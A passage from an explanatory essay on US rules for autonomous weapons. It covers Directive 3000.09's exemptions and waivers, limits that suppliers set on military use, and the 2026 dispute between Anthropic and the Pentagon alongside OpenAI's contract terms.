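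The drone in the example fits none of these categories, because it can search and strike alone after losing its link. The third exemption could cover a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at an uncrewed boat, but not one that shoots at a person approaching the boat. This reflects the difference between protecting a machine from other machines and killing someone to save it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need, which an army at war can nearly always claim. The directive is also an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress, and it gives the victims of a strike no right to sue.

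The president gave the Pentagon 90 days, ending on 3 September 2026, to update the directive. Lundgren and Wood used the 2023 wording in November, which suggests but does not prove that no replacement had appeared. The phrase "appropriate levels" is so flexible that a new version could keep it and still change a great deal, by widening the exemptions or letting lower-ranking officials approve weapons.

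Creating the planned Autonomous Warfare Command would not by itself change the law, or the directive's definition and two reviews. It could improve supervision if one headquarters collected reports of false alarms from every unit and grounded a fleet when the same fault appeared twice. But a command meant to expand autonomous warfare would also have reasons to play down such faults, so officials outside it should keep the power to refuse a weapon.

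### Limits that suppliers set

Some companies refuse uses of their products that the law would allow. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Companies can abandon such promises, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped its 2018 commitment not to develop artificial intelligence for weapons. Restrictions can also be hard to enforce. The Chinese manufacturer DJI suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept flying its drones, which they got through other sellers.

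The most serious clash between a supplier and a government came in early 2026. The US military was already using Anthropic's language model, Claude, on classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to allow the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove important for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them.

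The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself within the law. This is a strong objection to a supplier that tries to direct military policy, especially if the armed forces depend on its product. It is weaker against a supplier that declines to sell its product for a task at which it expects the product to fail. But an outsider cannot easily tell the two kinds of supplier apart, and an army might reasonably want its own test results before accepting the company's word.

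On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both actions, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. At that point Anthropic could keep working with other agencies but was still excluded from Pentagon contracts, and no court had decided whether a supplier may insist on such a limit.

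OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February order. The wording OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may exclude very little. OpenAI said the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when they signed it, which would at least guard against a looser directive later.

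The same agreement's technical condition that OpenAI supply its models only through the cloud may restrict more, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't use them. The models could still help choose targets before takeoff. Similarly, Anthropic's refusal did not cover systems in which a person makes the final decision. US forces reportedly used Claude with Maven in the war against Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. Neither company's terms apply to the small recognition networks that drone makers train themselves and run on cheap chips.
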